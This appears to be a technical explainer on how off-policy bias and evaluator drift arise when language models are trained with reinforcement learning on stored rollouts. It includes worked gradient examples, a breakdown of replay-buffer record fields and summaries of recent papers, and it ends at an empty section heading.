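# Off-policy bias and evaluator drift when language models are trained on stored data

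## Why training data is stored and what each record contains

Reinforcement learning trains a system on its own outputs. Each output receives a score, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, to improve reasoning, tool use and instruction following. Much of the data for this later training is therefore text the model wrote, which becomes outdated as training continues. After a few hundred updates, the model may hardly ever produce a response that used to be typical of it, and the developers may have replaced the judge that scored that response.

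Training a language model on stored data can introduce two kinds of error. Off-policy bias is the error caused by training on responses from an older version of the model. Evaluator drift is a change over time in a judge's scores or in their accuracy. Both arise from the normal steps of a training round, so this section describes those steps first.

### One round of training

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the text before it. A checkpoint is the saved weights of the policy at one moment. A rollout is one complete sample from a policy. In *Generate, Filter, Control, Replay*, Surana, Mundada and colleagues (2026) define it as running from the prompt to termination, including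 any intermediate reasoning and tool calls.

In each round the current checkpoint samples a batch of rollouts, usually several per prompt. An evaluator, which may be a short program or another model, gives each rollout a number, the reward. The trainer then adjusts the weights, and the updated policy samples the next batch. The adjustment follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

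Here J is the expected reward, which training is meant to raise, and r(x, y) is the reward of response y. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make y more probable. The bracket in front of it is the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline b(x), and it sets the size and sign of the move. The baseline is a reference level for the prompt, such as the policy's average reward on it. A response becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

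*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes REINFORCE, the oldest version of the method, as unbiased but highly variable when it uses raw rewards. Subtracting a baseline lowers the variance without changing the average gradient. The probabilities of all responses sum to one whatever the weights are, so the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over responses drawn from π is exactly zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives zero. This argument requires the responses to come from π. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the baseline can contribute to the average gradient if an older checkpoint generated them.

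Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without a critic. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

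With a single score per response, every token in response i gets the same advantage A_i. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of the eight responses in a group are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the policy improves until seven of eight responses are correct, each correct response gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. The advantage of a correct response with the same wording and score is now nearly four fifths smaller, only because more of the other responses in its group are correct.

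Two side effects of the formula matter for stored data. First, if all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, so the group uses its full generation budget and the model learns nothing from it (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2026). Second, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a bias from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong.

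### Where the score comes from

One of the three kinds of evaluator is the rule-based verifier, which checks something a program can decide. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using GRPO and two rule-based rewards, one for a final answer that matches the known solution and one for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which also indicates how much a policy can change from the checkpoint that generated its first rollouts.

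Qualities such as helpfulness can't be checked against an answer key, so developers train a reward model, a network that learns to score responses from comparisons in which people (or other models) chose the better of two. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, is the standard example. The usual training objective, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves this probability unchanged, so the absolute level of a reward model's scores means little by itself.

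The remaining option is to prompt a capable language model to judge responses, with written instructions on what to reward. Yang and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a prompted model scores or ranks the candidate responses itself. The evaluator then consists of the prompt as well as the model's weights. Developers also combine evaluators, such as a verifier for correctness and a reward model for style, in which case the stored reward mixes scores that can change independently.

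### Why anyone keeps old rollouts

By default, training discards rollouts after the update they were generated for. Generating new ones takes a lot of compute, because a language model produces one token at a time and needs a pass through the network for each. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* argues for reusing rollouts on the grounds that generation can take over 80% of total GPU time.

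The figure of over 80% for generation's share of the time fits workloads with very long responses, but for other workloads a share between about half and three quarters is a safer guess. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that in runs with responses capped at 16,000 tokens, generation took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. With caps of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier studies with shares of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%, but in their own runs they found 49% on ordinary production-style requests and 58% on a variant with longer chains of reasoning. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65–72%, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% over the first twenty steps of a run with a seven-billion-parameter model. These are shares of elapsed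 time per step, which may differ from shares of GPU time when generation and training run on separate machines.

The time saved by reusing rollouts depends on how much of each step is spent on generation. Suppose that stored rollouts replace half of each batch and that generation time falls in proportion. A step that spends 80% of its time on generation becomes 40% shorter, while one that spends 50% becomes 25% shorter. These estimates are optimistic when the trainer waits for the slowest response. *EfficientRollout* documents a step in which 99% of the responses were complete within 30 seconds but the last one took about 123 seconds. Halving the number of responses does little to shorten the wait if the slowest one is still among them. Asynchronous training reduces the wait more by letting the trainer continue without that response, which is a large part of its appeal.

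### Forms of reuse

The mildest form of off-policy training is taking several updates on one batch, which PPO and GRPO both allow. The first update is on-policy because the policy being trained, π, is still identical to the behaviour policy, μ, which is the checkpoint that generated the rollouts. Later updates are off-policy because π has changed since the rollouts were generated.

In asynchronous training, the samplers keep generating while the trainer keeps updating. If the trainer has made k updates since the checkpoint that generated a batch, the batch enters training with a lag, or staleness, of k. Lag is harder to count for long responses because they may have no single behaviour policy. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that pause unfinished responses and resume them later, so several policy versions can each generate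 part of one response.

A replay buffer stores past rollouts, and the trainer draws from it repeatedly. In *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025), each step generates fresh rollouts for a fraction δ of a batch of size B and fills the remainder from a first-in, first-out buffer with capacity C. If every fresh rollout enters the buffer, it leaves after about C/(δB) steps, so the buffer's size limits how old a stored rollout can get. In *ReFlow* (2026), samplers push each rollout into the buffer on completion, and the trainer reads only from the buffer. Replay can shorten or lengthen a step. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), where stored rollouts are added to the fresh ones, steps became 13% shorter for a model with 0.6 billion parameters but 24% longer for one with 4 billion.

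The use of stored preference pairs predates most of these techniques. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which is not strictly reinforcement learning, trains directly on these pairs without sampling new responses. The pairs often come from the model at the start of training or from a different model. Because they are not replaced, the gap between μ and π can keep widening throughout training.

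Finally, developers can carry rollouts from one run into another. *RLEP* (2025) keeps verified correct responses from the checkpoints of an earlier run, adds M of them to each group of G fresh ones, and computes advantages over the mixed group. The group mean no longer estimates how often the current policy succeeds, because M of the responses were chosen because they were correct. Sheng and colleagues archive a whole run in order, batch by batch. They trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate the archived responses, both correct and incorrect, with one update per batch and no rewards. Over 1,000 steps, its scores on four benchmarks stayed within about one percentage point of the original run's, on average. When they fed the archive through the original reinforcement-learning update, performance collapsed. The archive therefore holds most of what the run learned, but a trainer cannot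 treat it as fresh data.

### What a record contains

A stored rollout needs more than its text. The buffer in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is typical: each entry holds the full episode (prompt, model turns and tool or environment output), the log-probabilities under the behaviour policy, the reward, the training step at which the sampler collected it, and a priority that governs which entries the trainer uses and which the buffer discards. A complete record for the purposes of both errors has eight fields:

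| Field | When the policy changes | When the evaluator changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | still valid | still valid |
| Response | out of date as a sample of the policy | still valid |
| Token log-probabilities under μ | still valid | still valid |
| Score | still valid for this response | out of date |
| Advantage | out of date | out of date |
| Sampling priority | out of date | out of date if it depends on the score |
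| Policy version | still valid | still valid |
| Evaluator version | still valid | still valid |

The log-probabilities in this table record what μ assigned to the tokens at the moment of sampling, and they stay fixed while π changes with every update. Corrections for off-policy bias divide the probability under π by the probability under μ, so without the stored value a developer would have to reload the old checkpoint to get the denominator. Even then the result may be wrong because, as Gholipour and colleagues warn, the software that generates text and the software that trains can assign different probabilities to the same tokens with identical weights. Storing the response as its exact sequence of tokens is also safer, since log-probabilities belong to tokens and the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. If a response spans several checkpoints, the policy version has to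 be a list with an entry for each stretch of tokens.

The advantage goes out of date when either the evaluator or the policy changes, because it combines a score, which depends on the evaluator, with a baseline, which depends on how well the policy performs. In the eight-response example above, the score stayed at 1 while the advantage fell from 1.73 to 0.38. When the evaluator changes, the new one has to rescore every response in the group before the trainer can recompute the advantage, so the buffer should keep whole groups together. Even then, the new group mean reflects the checkpoint that wrote the responses, so it can't serve as a baseline for the current policy.

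Stored rollouts take up little memory. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, each rollout occupies half a mebibyte of main memory, and the largest buffer, with 12,344 rollouts, took up 6 GiB. The computation needed to update a record depends on which part is updated. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, recomputing the priorities of 100,000 entries takes at most a tenth of a second on a CPU. Updating a score requires running the evaluator again, and updating a response requires generating a new one, which is the work the buffer was meant to avoid.

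The evaluator version is the easiest field to leave out, and that same buffer design does not list it. The omission does no harm if the evaluator is a fixed answer-checking program. But if developers revise a reward model or prompted judge during the run, the buffer will contain scores from different versions. Developers can then use the collection step to tell which version produced a score only if someone kept a separate log of when each revision took effect.

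## How the two errors enter a single update

Off-policy bias enters an update through the stored responses, which come from μ instead of π, and evaluator drift enters through the scores of those responses. Simple algebra separates the two errors exactly, but they interact, so correcting one can change the size of the other.

### Separating the errors

Take a single prompt and leave out the baseline for now. Write r_old for the stored score of a response and r_new for the score the current evaluator gives the same response. The target gradient, which the trainer ought to follow, and the stored gradient, which it gets from unrepaired records, are

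$$g_{\text{target}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_{\text{new}}\,\nabla \log \pi\big], \qquad g_{\text{stored}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[r_{\text{old}}\,\nabla \log \pi\big]$$

The subscript on each average shows which policy generated the responses. Both averages contain the same factor ∇ log π, because the trainer computes it from the current weights no matter how old the response is. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that even with perfect scores, averaging over μ instead of π does not give the gradient of expected reward.

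Now add and subtract the gradient from old responses with new scores, E_μ[r_new ∇ log π]. The difference becomes

$$g_{\text{stored}} - g_{\text{target}} = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}_{\mu} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi})\big[r_{\text{new}}\,\nabla \log \pi\big]}_{\text{off-policy term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(r_{\text{old}} - r_{\text{new}})\,\nabla \log \pi\big]}_{\text{label term}}$$

The off-policy term uses the current evaluator's scores to compare the stored responses with those π would generate now. It is zero if π and μ are the same policy. The label term compares the stored responses' old scores with their new ones. It is zero if the evaluator has not changed. A larger buffer makes the estimate of the wrong gradient more precise but shrinks neither term, because both are differences between averages.

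Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use the same algebra to analyze predictive models that perform differently in two settings, such as two hospitals. Part of the change in performance comes from a different mix of patients, and the rest from different outcomes among similar patients. They warn that an overall average can be misleading, because the two kinds of change may be largest in different subgroups. In training, responses correspond to patients and scores to outcomes. A training batch covers many prompts, so its total error can also be small when the errors on individual prompts are large.

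### One prompt, two responses

Suppose the policy has only two possible responses to a prompt, A and B. A single parameter θ, the logit of A, sets the probabilities through π(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so a positive gradient makes A more likely. The checkpoint that filled the buffer chose A 80% of the time, so μ = (0.8, 0.2). The current policy chooses each response half the time, so π = (0.5, 0.5). The old evaluator scored A at 1 and B at 0. The new one scores A at 0.5 and B at 1. B is better by the new scores, so the correct update makes A less likely.

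For this policy ∇ log π equals 1 − π(A) = +0.5 for response A and −π(A) = −0.5 for response B. Each response contributes its probability times its score times this factor:

| Repair | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw stored data) | 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0 | +0.40 |
| Importance weights only | 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0 | +0.25 |
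| Rescoring only | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.5 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.25 | −0.125 |

Only the last row has the right sign, and it equals the target gradient exactly.

The importance weight of a response, its probability under π divided by that under μ, is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B. In a typical batch of ten stored responses, these weights make the eight copies of A count as five and the two copies of B count as five, which is the mix π would produce. For a response of many tokens, the weight is the product of the ratios for the individual tokens. Li (2025) derives this product in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of a training library, and adds that the trainer must treat the weight as a fixed number when it differentiates the loss. Otherwise the gradient gains an extra term,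 which in this example would shrink it from the correct −0.125 to about −0.04.

The example is also simplified because each response is a single choice, whereas each token in a real response depends on the text before it, called the prefix. Weighting each token only by its own ratio leaves the prefixes distributed as the sampler produced them. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* identifies the resulting error as a separate part of the off-policy bias. Weighting whole responses avoids this error, but Cao and colleagues note that the variance of these weights typically grows exponentially with response length, which is why trainers truncate or clip them.

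Rescoring corrects the scores, but the update still has the wrong sign. A's score is half of B's, but the buffer contains four times as many copies of A. If the trainer kept updating on the same rescored records without weights, the policy would settle at π(A) = 2/3, where the contributions of the two responses balance. The best policy under the new scores would always choose B. Cao and colleagues prove a more general result for objectives without a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. An update of this form can leave the best policy unchanged only if its weights at that policy are proportional to the whole-response importance weights for every stored response whose reward differs from the baseline.

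Rescoring alone has worked well elsewhere in reinforcement learning. *PEBBLE* (2021), which trained simulated robots on human preferences, relabelled all past experience whenever the reward model changed and found that this stabilised learning and greatly improved performance. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same procedure with a reward model trained on a language model's preferences. Both methods train policies using estimates of each action's value. Such a learner could estimate values of 0.5 for A and 1 for B from the rescored buffer, however rare B was in it. With a policy gradient without weights, the frequency of a response still directly affects the direction of the update after rescoring.

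### How much each error contributes

The raw gradient misses the target by 0.525, of which 0.225 comes from the off-policy term and 0.30 from the label term. Rescoring removes the label term and leaves an error of 0.225. Importance weights remove the off-policy error but leave an error of 0.375 instead of 0.30. They give more weight to B, the response whose score changed most, which enlarges the effect of the outdated scores.

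The shares therefore depend on the order of the repairs. If the trainer applies weights first, the off-policy error accounts for 0.15 and the outdated scores for 0.375, with the same total. Demographers and economists face this choice when they split a difference between two populations using the Kitagawa and Oaxaca–Blinder methods, which *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) compares. One option is to report the overlap as a third quantity, here −0.075. The percentage of a gradient's error attributed to off-policy bias means little unless readers know which scores went into the calculation.

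### Subtracting the mean score

Trainers normally subtract a baseline, and the obvious one for a stored batch is its own mean score. The raw batch has a mean of 0.8, so A's advantage is 0.2 and B's is −0.8. The gradient becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) \times (-0.5) = +0.16$$

After rescoring, the mean is 0.6 and the advantages are −0.1 and +0.4, which give

$$0.8 \times (-0.1) \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.4 \times (-0.5) = -0.08$$

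With the baseline, rescoring alone gives the right sign, but the gradient is only 64% of its correct size. The baseline matters because the average of ∇ log π over the stored responses is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3 instead of zero. Without a baseline, any positive average score therefore pushes the policy towards A because A is common in the buffer. The +0.10 from rescoring without a baseline was the sum of this push, 0.6 × 0.3 = +0.18, and −0.08 from the actual comparison between A and B. Its sign also depended on the evaluator's arbitrary zero point, since lowering both new scores by 0.5 would have changed +0.10 to −0.05.

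Importance weights are still needed after subtracting the mean. With weights, the average of ∇ log π is zero again, so the baseline changes nothing in expectation. Weights alone still give +0.25, and both repairs still give −0.125. Once the mean is subtracted, however, using weights alone makes the estimate worse, moving it from +0.16 to +0.25, further from the target. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't remove the problem either. In a large batch, it gives +0.40 for raw data and −0.40 after rescoring, while fresh responses with new scores would give −0.50.

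The correct sign also depends on there being only two responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with accurate scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, each with its own logit. An early checkpoint produced them with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, for a mean score of 0.3. The current policy produces them with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, for a mean of 0.7. The stored batch gives the middle response's logit a gradient of +0.08 because 0.5 is above the early checkpoint's mean. The correct gradient is −0.08, since 0.5 is below the current policy's mean. The evaluator has not changed, so rescoring would have no effect.

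In the two-response example, the error also changes size as training continues. If the trainer keeps using the same rescored batch with the same baseline, the gradient stays at −0.08 whatever π becomes. The correct gradient shrinks as A becomes rare, reaching −0.045 when π(A) has fallen to 0.1. An update that was too weak at the start is then almost twice as strong as it should be. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes how, in unweighted updates with scores of +1 and −1, responses with negative scores push π as far from μ as possible. Without safeguards, they drive logits towards minus infinity until the model's behaviour degenerates. Sheng and colleagues attribute a similar effect to the baseline. Once the policies differ, it moves the trained policy away from the one that generated the rollouts, and the gap can grow with each update.

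### When the errors cancel

Developers also use stored data to estimate the current policy's expected reward, for instance to compare checkpoints. The same split applies, without the factor ∇ log π. In the two-response example, the estimates are:

| Repair | Estimated expected reward | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw stored data) | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Importance weights only | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Rescoring only | 0.60 | −0.15 |
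| Both (true value) | 0.75 | 0 |

The raw estimate is the most accurate of the three incomplete ones. Its off-policy error is −0.15, because the buffer contains too few examples of B, the response the new evaluator scores higher. Its label error is +0.20, because the old evaluator scored the common response, A, higher than the new one does. These errors partly cancel, so correcting only one makes the estimate three to five times worse.

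This can mislead anyone who tests the repairs one at a time. A developer who added importance weights, then removed them because the estimate moved away from a trusted value, would have discarded a correct repair. The near-agreement between 0.80 and 0.75 also doesn't show that the buffer is safe to train on, because the raw gradient from the same records has the wrong sign.

Average scores over time have the same ambiguity. A drop from 0.80 to 0.75 on a monitoring chart could come from a change in the policy, the evaluator, or both. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these causes by having the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items, on which only a change in the judge can systematically shift the scores. Likewise, the responses in the example's buffer stay fixed when they are rescored, so the fall in their average from 0.80 to 0.60 is entirely due to the evaluator.

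### Whether the new score is the right target

Everything so far assumes that r_new is the score the policy should learn from. The algebra cannot establish this. Suppose the old evaluator was right and the new one has a fault. The correct gradient is then +0.25, importance weights alone would have found it, and rescoring would have reversed its sign. If r* stands for the true quality of a response, the error that remains after both repairs is

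$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(r_{\text{new}} - r^{*})\,\nabla \log \pi\big]$$

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive the corresponding expression for estimates of a policy's average quality, where the error is the evaluator's mean mistake on that policy's own responses. If that mean is zero, the estimated average is right, but the gradient can still be wrong. If A and B were both truly worth 0.75, the new evaluator's mistakes of −0.25 and +0.25 would cancel in the average. The correct gradient would be zero, but the fully repaired update would still be −0.125, which pushes towards B. For training, an evaluator's ability to rank the policy's responses correctly, and by the right margins, matters more than the accuracy of its average.

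A newer evaluator is not reliably better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested two upgrade paths for language-model judges on four datasets: larger versions of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series. Of the upgrades between successive models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a robust gain. New versions are not consistently stricter either. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient, and the new Gemma version was stricter on specially constructed test items but less clearly on the proposals. The new Mistral version was more lenient on average, but it also changed 59% of the set of proposals ranked in the top 30%. Subtracting the mean score would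 remove a uniform shift towards leniency, but a change in ranking would still affect the gradient.

The case for rescoring is strong when the developers changed the evaluator to fix a known fault and checked the result against trusted labels. It is much weaker when a provider has updated a judge without notice. Rescoring then still puts the whole buffer on one scale, but the developers need evidence that the judge is accurate before treating that scale as the better one.

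## Where off-policy bias comes from and how it grows

The two-response example started with a large gap between μ and π. In a real run they begin as the same policy, and after a few updates the gap may be barely measurable at any single token. It still matters because it accumulates over long responses and because the trainer can feed it back into its updates. The advantages and the software also add errors.

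### Small differences compound over a long response

One different token can change everything that follows it in a response. Let ε be the largest gap between π and μ at any prefix, measured as total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between their next-token probabilities). Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, prove a limit on how far the expected score can move. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and at most L decisions remain, the two policies' expected scores differ by at most

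$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^L \;\le\; L\varepsilon$$

In the proof, both policies run side by side, with random draws arranged so that the policies agree as often as possible. They pick the same token at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, so they produce identical responses with probability at least (1 − ε)^L. The scores differ only when the responses differ, and then by at most 1. The original proof covers an agent's searches and other actions, but the argument also applies to tokens.

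With ε = 0.001 and L = 2,000, (1 − ε)^L is about 0.14, so the bound is about 0.86. The same ε gives a bound of 0.10 at 100 tokens and 0.39 at 500. The simpler bound Lε gives 2 at 2,000 tokens, which is useless for a score that can't change by more than 1. Counting whole actions instead of tokens doesn't tighten the bound. Meng and colleagues allow at most 16 actions and 2,048 generated tokens per trajectory. If each action has 128 tokens, a gap of 0.001 per token can become 0.12 per action, and 16 such actions give a bound of 0.87.

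The figure of 0.86 is a worst case. It occurs, for example, when a response is correct only if all 2,000 tokens are right, the old policy never errs, and the current policy averages one error per thousand tokens. The expected score then falls from 1 to 0.14. Most differences between real policies do less harm, since many only reword a sentence. The score may therefore not change much in practice, but a small gap per token doesn't guarantee a small change.

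Developers often monitor the gap as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(μ‖π), which is the average of log μ − log π over samples from μ. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. A KL that looks small may not guarantee a small ε. Pinsker's inequality, which Meng and colleagues use to connect the two measures, limits ε to √(KL/2), so guaranteeing an ε of at most 0.001 requires a KL of at most 0.000002 at every prefix.

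### How the baseline amplifies a gap

The baseline averages out of the gradient only for responses from π, and Sheng and colleagues derive what it contributes for responses from μ. Take one prompt with scores of 0 or 1, let p be the share of μ's responses that are correct, and use p as the baseline. The replayed update is

$$g = w\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(r-p)\,\nabla\log\pi\big]$$

where w is a weight that depends on the algorithm. Now let μ⁺ be the distribution of μ's correct responses alone. Averaging over μ with a score of 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest is the same as averaging over μ⁺ and multiplying by p. In each KL divergence below, only the −log π part depends on the weights being trained, so

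$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r\,\nabla\log\pi] = -p\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{+}\|\pi), \qquad -p\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\nabla\log\pi] = +p\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$$

Adding the two gives the gradient of

$$w\,p\,\big[-\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{+}\|\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)\big]$$

The reward term pulls π towards the correct stored responses, while the baseline term pushes π away from μ, the policy that generated the data. This push is zero when π equals μ, because KL(μ‖π) is then at its minimum, but it appears as soon as the two policies differ.

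The raw batch from the earlier two-response example shows both parts. With its baseline of 0.8, the pull towards A is +0.40 and the push is −0.8 × 0.3 = −0.24, which add up to the +0.16 found there. In that example, the sum stays at +0.16 however far π moves, because the parts of the pull and the push that depend on π cancel. A small gap therefore wouldn't speed up its own growth.

Long responses lose this protection because the same baseline is used for every prefix. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) describes the effect at a single prefix, crediting the analysis to Marek and Ryabinin. The expected advantage is negative after an error, whatever token comes next, and positive after a promising start. On old data, the part of the update that comes from this average advantage pulls π towards μ at promising prefixes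 and pushes it away after errors.

Suppose, for instance, that a response has already gone wrong and every continuation has an advantage of −0.5. The old policy chose token C 60% of the time and token D otherwise, while the current policy chooses C 65% of the time. Neither token is better, so the correct update is zero. The stored data instead give C's logit a gradient of

$$-0.5 \times (0.6 \times 0.35 - 0.4 \times 0.65) = +0.025$$

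which makes C still more likely. If π(C) were 75%, so that the gap was three times as large, the gradient would be +0.075, also three times as large. Each update widens the gap and thereby strengthens the next one.

Sheng and colleagues tested this by replaying complete runs from the same base model, using the same batches in the same order with the original rewards and settings. A fully deterministic computation would reproduce the original run, so any departure had to begin with small numerical or random differences. The original runs used MaxRL, which divides the advantage by the prompt's success rate.

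When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained for 1,000 steps on the mathematics dataset Polaris-53K, the uncorrected replay's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose at first, then fell almost to zero by step 100. With truncated importance weights on each token, the replay followed the original run until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered. For SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, trained on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the KL per token between the original and replayed policies grew by several orders of magnitude as the uncorrected replay collapsed. Subtracting the average gradient at each prefix slowed this growth, but even when combined with importance weights, it left the replay behind the original run in the end.

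MaxRL may be a hard case for off-policy training on difficult prompts. Its weight w is 1/p, so the factor wp in front of both KL terms is 1 however rarely the model succeeds. At a success rate of 10%, the factor is only 0.33 for GRPO, where it equals √(p/(1 − p)), and 0.1 for plain REINFORCE, where it equals p. On easy prompts, GRPO's factor is larger than MaxRL's, reaching 3 at a success rate of 90%.

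One replay did not collapse. Sheng and colleagues replayed the MaxRL updates of a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, an image-classification dataset, and finished within 0.6 percentage points of the original run. Based on the algebra, the reason may be that a classifier's response is a single choice, so there are no later prefixes at which one baseline could be wrong, and the cancellation in the two-response example applies. They did not test this explanation, and image classification differs from language modelling in many other ways.

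### Imitating the archive instead

The same derivation suggests a stable way to use the archive, which is to train π to imitate all the stored responses. This minimises KL(μ‖π), which the baseline term increases. Sheng and colleagues call this method maximum likelihood replay, and it is the reward-free imitation that closely tracked the original run. After each batch, the student approaches the checkpoint that generated it, so it stays about one step behind the original run.

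The order of the batches matters a great deal. When the student trained on the Polaris batches in reverse, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as it reached the early batches. With shuffled batches, accuracy plateaued below that of the original run. Imitating old rollouts late in training can therefore undo progress, even when training doesn't collapse.

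Much of the archive is also unnecessary if only the final model matters. Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained repeatedly to imitate just the last batch of 4,096 rollouts. It came within one percentage point of the original run's final scores on MATH-500, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and logic puzzles, where it had started 72 points behind. SmolLM2 needed more data. Its gap was 5.2 points with one batch, 3.0 with five and 0.9 with fifty. In a maze task, training on data from the last step alone gave a success rate of 16%, compared with 25% for the original run, and using the last ten steps nearly closed the gap.

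The archive can also train a different model. Qwen3-0.6B-Base did about as well on two mathematics benchmarks when it imitated the larger model's rollouts as when it learned from fresh samples of the final checkpoint. Imitation also worked on archives from GRPO and from RLOO, another method with a baseline. But imitation recovers a policy that reinforcement learning has already found. It uses no scores, so it can't benefit from a better evaluator. The student also learns any preferences of the old evaluator that shaped the original run, because they are reflected in the responses.

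### Advantages that depend on old continuations

A token's advantage depends on the tokens that follow it. In stored data, the old policy μ generated those tokens, so the advantage can be wrong for the current policy. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this error advantage staleness. Suppose a response can begin with either of two methods, M or N, and both policies choose between them equally often. The old policy completed M correctly 20% of the time, and the current policy does so 80% of the time. Both complete N correctly half the time. In the stored data the average score is 0.35, so M has an average advantage of −0.15 and N has +0.15. For the current policy the average score is 0.65, so M has an average advantage of +0.15 and N has −0.15.

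An importance weight on the choice of method doesn't correct the error, because both policies make that choice with the same probabilities, so the weight is 1. A weight for the whole response would include the later tokens and correct the error, but it would have the high variance described earlier. GRPO's advantages have the same error, since every reward in the group depends on how the old policy finished its response.

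Hu and colleagues show what PPO's critic learns from such data. PPO computes the advantage from the critic's prediction error at each token, which is the reward plus the change in predicted value. Without a correction, a critic that fits the stored data exactly learns the values of μ, even if the trainer has weighted the policy update properly. If the trainer multiplies each prediction error by its token's importance weight, the exact fit becomes the value of π. Limiting the weights to a range to control the variance gives the value of a policy between μ and π.

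Coupled Off-Policy Correction (COPC) uses limited weights inside the advantage and separately drops tokens from the policy update if their weights are too extreme. When only the corrected advantages were replaced with ordinary ones, average accuracy fell from 50.3% to 48.1% on mathematics with tool use (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) and from 44.6% to 40.8% on question answering with search (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct). On search, the ablated version also deteriorated sharply late in training. The full method reached similar accuracy on AIME 2025 whether the data was 8 or 64 steps old. These effects are sizeable, though each task involved a single model.

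The two corrections interact, as in the two-response example. Hu and colleagues split the error into one part from the policy weights, one from the advantages, and the product of those two errors, which can add to the other parts or offset them. They then varied the limits on the policy weights and the advantage weights, using data 8, 12 and 16 steps old. At all three ages, loosening the advantage limits helped when the policy limits were tight and hurt when the policy limits were loose.

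### Same weights, different probabilities

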